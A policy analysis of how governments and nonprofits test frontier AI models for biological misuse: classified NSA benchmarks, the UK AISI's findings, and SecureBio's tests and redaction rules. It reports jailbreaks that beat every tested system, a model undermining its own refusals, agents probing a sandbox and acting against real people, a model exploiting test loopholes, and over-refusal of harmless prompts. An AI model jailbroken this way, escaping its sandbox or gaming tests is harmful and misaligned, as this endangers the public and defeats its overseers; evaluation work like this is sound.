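Mingyan Liu makes a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA helps write the benchmark, and its director then judges models by it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The director could designate a harmless model and delay it needlessly, or miss a dangerous one, which would then be released without the extra precautions. Liu also thinks developers have less reason to volunteer if they can't see what the government tests or whether it treats every company alike.

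The NSA shares the benchmark with the Treasury and Homeland Security, so it is not quite both author and sole judge. Many regulators also write the standards they apply, but a company can usually read the standard, see the reasons for a decision and challenge it. Here the standard is secret, and the order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor concludes that developers would have limited ability to contest a designation. The combination of one powerful judge and a secret standard makes Liu's objection strong.

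### Liu's proposal for cleared outside assessors

Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). These are independently run, often by a university or nonprofit, and do research for a US agency under a long-term agreement. Liu names four that work for the defence department: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have cleared staff and secure facilities.

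The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* sets out the process in five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the defence department assigns an FFRDC, and the developer gives that FFRDC access.
3. The FFRDC tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full records.
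4. It sends its sponsor a classified report, which finds for each standard that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined.
5. The NSA director reads the report and decides whether to designate the model.

The director could still overrule the assessors, but there would be a written record made by someone else. Members of Congress and inspectors with clearances could later compare the director's decision with that record. The "undetermined" category is also useful because it lets assessors report an inconclusive test without having to pass or fail the model.

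The assessors would be independent of AI companies, since the government pays them and their agreements restrict outside work, but they would be less independent of the government. The defence department, which includes the NSA, would fund and assign the work, and the NSA directly sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center on Liu's list. Liu concedes that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the present arrangement. That seems fair, though a center that the NSA does not sponsor would be better still.

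Liu compares the plan with FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. The comparison supports separating the tester from the decision-maker. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a cloud company can check its own service against them and argue with the assessor, whereas the benchmark and report would stay classified under Liu's plan. Adding an FFRDC would give officials better evidence, but the public would see no more of it unless the government also published something like the yearly number of designations and how often the director disagreed with the assessors.

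Liu estimates that the plan would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It would need 38 to 58 staff-years of technical work annually, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the defense department to buy from its FFRDCs. With 15 to 30 evaluations a year, the running costs would be about $1.3 million per evaluation if $20 million covers 15, and about $1.7 million if $50 million covers 30. Liu stresses that these figures are rough, because the department does not publish how it divides staff-years among its centers.

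The first-year cost alone is 3 to 7.5 times CAISI's annual allocation of $10 million, a figure reported by the Associated Press. This weakens Liu's argument that CAISI has too little money to test models within 30 days, because FFRDCs would also need new money and Congress could give the same amount to CAISI. Liu's other reason for not using CAISI is more persuasive. The order keeps authority with national security agencies, which are more likely to share a classified benchmark with centers that already do secret work for them.

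A civilian agency could also sponsor an FFRDC. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one at the Commerce Department that would work alongside CAISI. Its sponsor would have no part in designating models, and other countries might more readily accept its biological tests as defensive. But as a new organisation, it would have to build the secure facilities and trust that Liu's four already have.

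### Would it bring in academic biologists?

Probably few academic experts have security clearances. Liu recommends federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) partly because they have the clearances and secure facilities that academic experts lack. The proposal would do without those experts, which may be acceptable for hacking, where the four proposed centers have plenty of skilled staff. Liu chose the centers for their work on computing and cybersecurity and does not claim that they could assess biological weapons.

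A biological version would need different centers. Los Alamos and most other Energy Department laboratories are FFRDCs and employ biologists. The Department of Homeland Security set up another, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center in Maryland, to study biological threats. Using these centers would provide secure space and some of the necessary expertise, but it would leave out most of the people who have spent years working with a particular virus.

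A university's role in running an FFRDC makes little difference here. MIT manages Lincoln Laboratory, but an MIT virologist would still need a clearance, which can take months to get, before reading a classified report there. Normally only US citizens qualify, so many researchers in American laboratories could not take part. Scientists whose careers depend on publishing freely might reasonably refuse to get a clearance for a few weeks of testing a model, because some agencies require people with clearances to submit related writing for review before publishing it.

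Since a developer may offer only 30 days of access, the government would have to give biologists security clearances before it knew which model they would test. In the same paper with Rosen, Joe O'Brien, also at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests a reserve of cleared experts for the government to call on in emergencies. An FFRDC could use a similar reserve for routine tests. If the reserve had 30 biologists from different fields and a model gave a surprising answer about plant disease, the center could call in the two or three who knew the subject.

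Biologists without clearances could still help with the parts of the work that do not need to be secret. They could write questions based on open science, check that the marking scheme accepts every correct method, and identify laboratory skills that a written test would miss. They could do this before anyone tests the model, so they would not need to see its answers. But they would not learn which of their questions mattered, and they could not spot when a cleared assessor with less experience in their field misjudged an answer.

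## The UK's AI Security Institute and AI Biosecurity Lab

The US government has kept most of its recent biological test results to itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also works with security agencies, but it publishes some of its findings on biology. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier systems. Like CAISI, it relies on companies to volunteer their models. In October 2026 the British government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, whose first job is to use AI against biological threats, not to evaluate AI models.

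### Staff and borrowed expertise

AISI's chemistry and biology team has about 20 people. According to AISI recruitment material, they include machine-learning engineers, virologists, bacteriologists and specialists in chemical and biological weapons policy. The team also employs behavioural scientists, who can study how people use a model's advice as well as whether the advice is correct.

Twenty people can't cover every field of biology, so the team shares data and does joint technical work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Ministry of Defence and its research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI also shares its findings with national security partners as well as AI companies. These partnerships should give AISI some of the threat knowledge that CAISI has to get from other agencies,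 but the public can't tell how much secret information the biology tests use.

Outside groups also supply expertise. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, the purchasing team for two government departments, advertised for suppliers in *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (August 2024). AISI has also done joint research with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. These arrangements let academics work on biological safeguards without joining the government.

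### Access to models before release

AISI has voluntary agreements with the main developers, who give it models before release. It tests each model and sends the findings to the developer, which can then strengthen its safeguards. AISI also judges models against the developers' own risk thresholds, so in principle it could check claims like Anthropic's that a model has not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for help with new weapons.

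Britain's access to the AI models it tests for chemical and biological misuse is not permanent, though its staff and methods may be. King's College London counts this ability to test models as a standing capacity. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that in spring 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. By September, Anthropic was not sharing the newer Mythos 5.1 with AISI.

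The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US officials test new models before the British did, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted time to secure US systems first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

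The dispute ended quickly when Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI would again receive leading models before release, NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported. AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

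The official's explanation was about computer security, but withholding a model also stops the biologists from testing it. Britain could pass a law requiring developers to provide access, but that might not help if the US government told an American company to refuse.

### The biological findings of December 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines two years of tests on models released up to October of that year. Its biology results come from question sets, planning tasks, computer-based design tasks and studies of people.

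AISI wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. Human experts scored an average of 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. Relative to the experts' biology score, the best models scored about 40% lower in 2022 (roughly 23% of the available marks) and up to 60% higher in 2025 (roughly 61%).

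Outscoring this group shows that models can answer a wide range of questions well, but not that they would outscore a specialist on questions in the specialist's own field. Most biologists know only a narrow field well. AISI also counted some people without PhDs as equivalent experts, such as those who had worked on biosecurity policy for at least four years, and these people might know little about laboratory technique.

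Some of the questions asked how to fix experiments that had gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored about 83%. AISI says every frontier model it now tests does better than the experts at this. It also gave models photographs of problems that a beginner might meet in the laboratory, and ran each of three tasks 20 times per model. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on these tasks, and models first beat them in mid-2025. The ability to work from photographs matters for novices, who may not know how to describe a problem in words.

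Other language models graded the troubleshooting answers. AISI says checking these automatic graders remains a major part of its work on methods. An error in the grader could affect every model's results, so the trend over time is probably more reliable than any single score.

Models did less well at designing plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find and download the right sequences from online databases with only general instructions, but they struggled to complete a design. AISI still thinks AI help could cut the work from weeks to days.

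### How much the models helped novices

AISI also measured uplift by asking people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for a virology task, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are not the same as chances. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 10% chance of success is odds of 1 to 9. The main text of the report does not give the two groups' success rates, and the practical meaning of the result depends heavily on them:

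| Success rate with the internet alone | Success rate implied by 4.7 times the odds | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 5% | Under 4 percentage points |
| 10% | About 34% | 24 percentage points |
| 50% | About 82% | 32 percentage points |

If about 10% of the internet group succeeded, even the low end of the confidence interval would be a large effect, because about 24% would succeed with a model.

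AISI scored instructions written by the models on a ten-point scale, on which any score below five meant that an essential component was missing. Models first produced feasible instructions in late 2024. Staff then checked a selection of them in a laboratory, which is better evidence than most developers offer for their written tests. The check shows that the instructions can work, but it does not show that a novice could follow them.

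In AISI's internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The published summary doesn't include the number of participants or how people without a model performed. The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret, because determined people may both ask the model more questions and try harder in the lab.

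The news site Transformer ran the headline *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI itself wrote, more cautiously, that some of the barriers that limit risky research to trained specialists "are eroding". The published numbers support that claim for planning and troubleshooting, but they don't yet show how many more novices could finish the practical work.

### Breaking the safeguards

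A capable model is less dangerous if its safeguards prevent misuse, so AISI also tries to get around them. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. They have found one for every system they have tested.

The effort needed to get a model to answer requests for help with biological misuse varies a great deal. Testers tried this on two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes and an already public technique for the earlier model, but more than seven hours and a new technique for the later one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It also cautions that a model may comply with a request and still give wrong answers.

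Seven hours of expert work is an obstacle for a casual user but not for a determined group, and the figure may already be out of date. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once somebody has built such a tool, an attack may need much less human time.

People can also strip the safeguards from models they download, so some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In the August 2025 study with EleutherAI, AISI's Stephen Casper said that filtering the data left a language model with no basis for acquiring dangerous abilities, even when people tried to train it further (University of Oxford, 2025).

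AISI's newer work on specialised models is less encouraging. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering worked well and selectively on downloadable protein models, but that further training might undo its effects. The difference from the earlier result may come from the type of model or how the researchers tested it, so the earlier success does not show what developers of biological tools should do.

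AISI also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Some developers publish a paper about a risky tool but give the tool itself only to approved users. If an agent can recreate the tool from the paper, vetting users offers much less protection.

### What AISI withholds

The trends report gives a fairly full account of the methods but leaves out most of the details about individual models.

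| What AISI withholds | What it publishes instead | Reason in the report's main text |
|---|---|---|
| Details of high-risk test items | The type of task, the number of questions and the marking method | To prevent misuse |
| Model names in the biology results | The best result that any model had reached by each date | The report is meant to show trends, not compare models or developers |
| Verdicts on developers' risk thresholds | A statement that AISI makes these assessments | None |
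| Full results of its laboratory studies | A summary of what novices achieved | None, but AISI said it hoped to release more |

Withholding the test items is easy to justify, but the case for withholding the models' names is weaker because developers publish biology scores for their own models. Readers may also guess some of the names by comparing the dates on the charts with the release dates of well-known models.

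Leaving out the names also protects companies from embarrassment. AISI found that simple, widely known jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took experts many hours to break. Without the names, a hospital or a legislator can't tell which companies neglected their safeguards. AISI could name a company after giving it time to fix the problem, although the company might then refuse to submit its next model for testing.

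AISI has been more open about models' hacking abilities than about their biological ones. In 2026 it published separate evaluations of the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a joint one with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its list of posts up to early November includes no such evaluation for biology, although its 2024 reports with the Americans named the models and included some biological results. It does not appear to have explained the difference. One possible reason is that defenders can act on a warning about hacking much faster than on one about biology.

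The most serious omission is AISI's verdict on whether a model reaches a biological risk threshold. If a developer announced that its new model fell below a threshold and AISI privately disagreed, the company and some officials would know, but the public would see only the company's claim. AISI could publish a single sentence saying whether it agreed.

AISI's security also matters to companies deciding what to share with it. In April 2026 it reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the organisation's name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. In a later cyber test, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this episode too and described its security improvements in October. If its biology tests run on the same systems, a capable agent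 could leak hazardous material, as careless or dishonest staff could.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The government announced the lab on 24 October 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will start by working to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

Neither task involves testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* nevertheless described one of the lab's two objectives as making sure that AI does not help anyone build a weapon. The confusion is understandable because the government's wider mission for the lab includes preventing biological threats and covers risks that AI makes possible. The lab could take on some evaluation later, but for now AISI is responsible for it. AISI is to receive another £120 million from the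 same funding package.

The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. It will work with Dstl, the UK Health Security Agency and the Animal and Plant Health Agency, which the government is linking more closely through the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. Its announced backing comes from three places:

- The government will provide £100 million.
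- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support.

Google DeepMind will join research projects and may give access to its Gemini and scientific models. Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will share its models and expertise.

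Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the two AI companies are not contributing cash. The government did not name a director, site or start date, or say how many years its £100 million must cover. It would be £25 million a year over four years, or £10 million a year over ten. According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, the government also announced £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures, which brings public funding for the wider initiative to £165 million.

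### Funding from the companies that create some of the risk

If the companies deliver everything they have offered, they will supply two-thirds of the lab's announced backing. Their models also create part of the danger the lab exists to reduce. A lab that depends on them may hesitate to publish findings that make them look careless or to recommend restrictions on their products.

Another problem is that contributions in kind influence how the lab works. It can spend OpenAI credits only with OpenAI. If its scientists could detect outbreaks best by collecting more samples and using a small, free model, they would need cash for the sampling, while millions of pounds in credits sat unused. They might then design projects around language models because they had credits to spend on them.

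The credits' headline value may also exceed their cost to the companies. If a company spends 40p to provide computing it normally sells for £1, £100 million of credits costs it £40 million, and any credits the lab never uses cost it almost nothing. The company still gets publicity for the full amount and close contact with the officials who may later regulate it. Those connections already exist. Reid (2026) noted in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

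The objection would be much stronger if the lab judged its donors' models, because a failed evaluation may stop a developer from releasing a model. Finding a new virus sooner does the developer no harm, and in most of the lab's early work the companies and the public want the same result.

The lab also plans to help the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decide how to regulate medicines designed by AI. The lab's corporate partners build models that people can use to design medicines, so they have a direct interest in the advice. The lab could reduce this conflict of interest by paying for the work entirely from public money and keeping staff who manage the donations out of it.

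Supporters can reply that people defending against disease could not otherwise afford the best models. Buying £200 million of credits would cost twice the lab's public budget. If attackers can use frontier models, it would be perverse to limit defenders to worse ones because of who paid for the better ones.

This is a good argument for only some of the help. The lab might not need £200 million of credits, and the government could buy a smaller amount. Trusted access is harder to replace, because a developer's ordinary service may refuse legitimate questions about dangerous pathogens, and the lab can't get round those refusals by paying more. But a developer could approve the lab as a trusted user and still charge for the computing. METR took a similar approach when it evaluated Anthropic's Opus 5.5, accepting access from the company but no payment.

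Having several donors protects the lab a little, since it could turn to one company if another withdrew, but not if the US government restricted all of them. American officials had just interrupted AISI's access to new models, and earlier in 2026 they had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. A US government decision could stop a British disease-detection system built on American models from working, perhaps during an outbreak.

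The government hasn't published detailed terms for the donations. The most useful terms would let the lab publish without a donor's approval, use rival models, and keep its access for a fixed period even if it criticised the donor. Regular reports of how many credits the lab had used, and on what, would also show whether its scientists got anything close to £200 million of value from the donations.

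## SecureBio and other evaluators outside government

AISI usually leaves models' names out of its biology results, but SecureBio, a nonprofit evaluator, publishes them, along with scores, refusal rates and the dates it had access. Third-party evaluators like SecureBio work mainly from open science, so they can work with virologists who have no security clearance and publish without a government's permission. But they seldom know what real attackers have tried, and they can test a commercial model before its release only if the developer lets them.

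### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), has 322 expert-written questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, such as isolating a virus, growing tissue and working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous. Excluding hazardous material makes the test safer to share with developers, but a high score therefore shows skill in work close to weapons work rather than in weapons work itself.

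In SecureBio's tests with fixed options, people and models score on a question only if they select every correct answer, so virologists could still get most laboratory decisions right despite the experts' average of about 22%. An expert who judged each of five options correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right only 22% of the time. Someone who judged each option correctly 88% of the time would score about 53%, so a moderate improvement in judgement can more than double the score.

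In April 2026, GPT-5.5 became the first OpenAI model to beat every expert who took the test. Of the models SecureBio had tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a slightly higher score for OpenAI's next flagship, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one for a model anyone can download.

| Model | Date | Who reported the score | Score |
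|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | SecureBio | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | SecureBio | About 54% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Anthropic | 58% |
| Beam, questions without images | November 2026 | Reflection AI | 52% |

The last score is only roughly comparable with the others because Reflection AI left out the questions with images, on which models may do worse, and describes the full test as having 279 questions, not 322. Even so, a downloadable model seems to have nearly matched the leading commercial model's April performance on this test within seven months.

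Comparisons with experts are also less precise than they look, because SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions. On another of its tests, the one expert who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered only two questions. Someone who gets 22% of questions right on average has about a 5% chance of getting both right, so with enough experts, somebody will probably score 100% by luck.

The test costs little to rerun on each new model, which helps to explain its wide use. Mueller and Donoughe, who run SecureBio and its AI team, report in *2025 in Review* (2026) that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their model reports or risk frameworks. They also say it is an open question how scores translate into real-world risk.

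### The 153-person laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading language models helped novices in a laboratory. They chose the models partly for their strong results on the VCT. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques.

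The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no protocols or teacher. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with language models completed the sequence, and five people without them. Almost everyone had expected more.

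| Share completing the core sequence | With language models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The difference of one person is too small to show that the models hindered participants. So few people finished that the trial could also have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time.

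After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks, which included measuring liquids accurately and measuring RNA. They estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a slight hindrance, no effect or a substantial benefit. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, though most of the evidence for it comes from analyses other than the main one.

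These results look much weaker than AISI's finding that novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions. The two findings are compatible if models help more with planning than with manual work. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense because skills such as keeping cells free of contamination are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

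In the trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, whereas AISI found a link between heavier use and success. AISI's studies may have involved stronger models or different tasks, but the trial's result is a reason not to assume that asking a model more questions improves laboratory work.

The trial mostly used models that were current in June 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in its last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They published six months after the last session, and by then developers had released newer models. A trial like this can still show how much a good test score meant in practice, which helps people interpret later scores.

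### Who paid for the trial, and how it handled the hazards

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, funded the trial together with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Some of the Forum's members made the models in the trial, so a finding of little uplift is in their interest. The researchers made the result hard to influence by registering their main measure in advance, having an independent statistician assign people to groups, and keeping the staff who judged the samples from knowing which group had produced them.

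The arrangements for publication were weaker. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised it. The board included Kathleen Vogel, who had studied the H5N1 review, but also a representative from each of two funders, the Forum and Sentinel Bio. It allowed a detailed account of a fairly reassuring result. Nobody outside can tell whether it would have allowed one of an alarming result, and it would have been better to keep funders off a board that decides what is published.

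Hong and colleagues reduced the hazard mainly by choosing safer tasks. Participants worked with harmless bacteria, cells free of human pathogens and a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers also kept the tasks biologically separate, so the product of one was not an ingredient of the next. They could therefore publish the goals, the standards for success and the analysis code. These choices made the trial less realistic, because nobody had to join the steps into one project, find suppliers or set up a laboratory.

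### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, using question sets and agent tasks. Three of its biologists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that screen users' requests, but the model could still refuse them.

GPT-5.5 refused so many attempts at a protein-design task that SecureBio could not draw firm conclusions about its ability. Its refusals were also an unreliable safeguard. The model sometimes declined a risky request and suggested a harmless alternative, but then gave an answer that would have solved the original problem, so a test that only counted refusals would have recorded the reply as safe.

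The biologists learned things that a question set would have missed. One described the samples and aim of an unpublished study, and the model proposed experiments much like those the study's researchers had done. The model also misread a paper and repeated the mistake until an expert pointed it out. SecureBio concluded that the model could help experts with sophisticated planning, but that its tendency to give general advice probably made it less helpful to novices.

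For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a version with its safeguards removed, which SecureBio calls "railfree". The version intended for release refused a task on evading DNA-synthesis companies' screening. The railfree version did better on it than any model SecureBio had tested before. In most attempts it found a known way past one commercial screening tool, although SecureBio thought an attacker would find the method inconvenient.

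SecureBio then tested the safeguards with BioTIER, its set of 542 prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with more than 90% for the best systems. SecureBio ran this test after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations, so the result could inform the wider release but not the first one.

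A developer can raise a model's refusal score by making it refuse more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95% of the prompts it should have refused but answered only 82% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the harmless prompts but refused only 49% of those it should have refused.

The same issue described a rival test from Latch.bio, which hides the hazard in realistic laboratory problems instead of stating it in the request. The best model on that test, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 51.5% on a measure that balances refusing against helping. The two tests covered different models and scored them differently, but comparing the two evaluators' results suggests that a model can look well protected against obvious requests and much less protected against subtle ones.

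A test before release also covers only the version the testers receive. In April, SecureBio scored GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on 96 questions about rare specialist knowledge. Its later report implies a score of about 59%. The released model may have been better, or SecureBio may have run it with different settings or software.

OpenAI decided what the results meant for the release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and describes corresponding safeguards. SecureBio can publish evidence relevant to such a decision but has no authority over it.

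### Who may redact what

SecureBio helped write AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators published by the AI Evaluator Forum. *Five Things* lists METR, Epoch AI, Transluce, AVERI, GovAI and a dozen universities among the other institutions behind it. The standard is meant to show readers whether an evaluator had enough independence and access for its findings to be credible. SecureBio has published the rules it follows under AEF-1 and some it has added.

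SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, and for one without filters or safety training. It reports which versions it received. If it thinks its access was too limited to assess the model properly, it says so publicly.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and refuses payment from others. It discloses which arrangement applied and never accepts funding that depends on the result.

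SecureBio writes its own report and shows it to the developer before publication. The rules then treat three kinds of material differently:

| Material | Who can have it removed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's confidential business information | The developer identifies it | It may not be used to hide poor performance |
| Hazardous biological information | SecureBio | It falls within BioTIER's list of things to refuse, or outside experts or officials advise removing it |
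| Unfavourable findings | Nobody | None |

When SecureBio removes material, it also states whether the omission affects its conclusions. Readers of the government's redacted framework for cyber tests get no such statement. The arrangement also gives SecureBio more control than METR had over its summary for Claude Opus 5.5.

The weakest point is probably the exception for business information. A developer might argue that publishing the number of attempts a safeguard withstood would help its competitors. SecureBio's rules forbid using redaction to conceal a bad result, but they don't name an outside party to settle disagreements. AEF-1 is also voluntary, so an evaluator that breaks it risks little besides its reputation.

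SecureBio's test for hazardous information is more open than classification, because it starts from a written list, and people from universities, civil society and government can advise on doubtful cases. But SecureBio wrote the list itself, and it has less power than a government to punish a former employee who leaks information. An international network of government testing bodies, which includes AISI, has also argued that evaluators should disclose sensitive test data selectively.

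### How the questions stay private

SecureBio publishes some of its tests, shares some with partners and keeps others internal. When it runs private tests for developers, it does not give them the answers or scoring guides. It reports only overall scores, so that a company can't work out which questions its model failed and train the model on them. Its contracts forbid training on any of its tests.

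In addition to the contracts, SecureBio puts canary strings in its tests. These are unusual pieces of text that can show whether a test has leaked into public or training data. SecureBio also keeps holdout sets, tasks that no outsider sees, and checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it has shared.

A holdout set has to be fairly large to be useful. Suppose a model gets 70% of 200 shared questions right, but only 55% of 100 hidden ones. If the two sets are equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, so the shared questions have probably leaked. With 20 hidden questions, chance would produce the same gap about 17% of the time. Writing a hundred extra questions that nobody will see for years is a considerable amount of work for a small group with few specialists.

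A developer can also use an outside group to guard against its own bias. *Five Things* describes how OpenAI wrote a 129-problem computational biology test, published 10 problems, gave 50 more to the testing company Artificial Analysis to score independently, and kept the rest private.

Reporting only overall scores makes it harder for outsiders to interpret a result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests, including what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results influenced decisions. Developers can disclose all of this without publishing the questions. NTI (2026) describes a working group that is trying to make different organisations' biological results comparable. The group treats a score as describing a whole system, including its tools, settings and safeguards,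 not just the model. It uses only lawful public information and reviews its papers for sensitive content before circulating them, which shows that much of the work on method can be done without secret information.

### Money from developers and governments

SecureBio's rules cover payment for a single assessment, but it has other ties to the companies it tests. Mueller and Donoughe report that in 2025 it licensed its tests to several leading developers. It also supplied lists of dangerous biological topics and training data, which several developers used to decide what to keep out of their models. Its grants came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and from what their review calls the Foundation Model Forum, presumably the industry's Frontier Model Forum.

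This work probably makes models safer, and few other groups could do it. But if SecureBio helps a company filter dangerous knowledge out of a model and then tests whether the model has that knowledge, it is partly evaluating its own work, since a disappointing score would reflect on its advice as well as on the model. SecureBio also might not want to lose a customer that licenses its tests, even if no payment depends on a particular result. Having a different group test any model that SecureBio helped to filter would remove the first conflict of interest but not this financial one.

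SecureBio has a contract with CAISI for research and development in biology, and takes part in another to supply biological evaluations to the European Union's AI Office. Its staff have also briefed CAISI, national security officials and an advisory committee on export controls. Through the contracts, the government can get tests from people it would struggle to hire, and SecureBio gets income that does not depend on developers. The work may go unpublished, since CAISI has mostly stopped releasing its assessments.

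METR is funded by donations instead. Developers give it free access to their models, so it too depends on their goodwill, though not for salaries. It has still published findings that are awkward for them. According to *Five Things*, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules and exploited loopholes in its tests more than any other model it had evaluated.

### Laws and proposals that rely on outside evaluators

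The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses biological risk most directly. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories have to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with three other kinds, and bring in qualified independent evaluators. The two main exceptions to the evaluator requirement are for models about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, and for developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could apply quite often to biological weapons, because the field has few specialists.

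The White House accord of September 2026 is looser. Companies promised to hire outside assessors, but an assessor could check that a company has and follows a biosecurity policy without asking a model any questions about biology. Whether the accord leads to more biological testing therefore depends on what each company asks its assessor to do.

Some American states are moving towards accrediting private bodies to check AI systems. *Five Things* reported in July that Connecticut and Virginia had passed bills related to these bodies, known as independent verification organisations. Accreditation determines who may check a company, but the checks will include biological tests only if the standards that the checkers apply require them.

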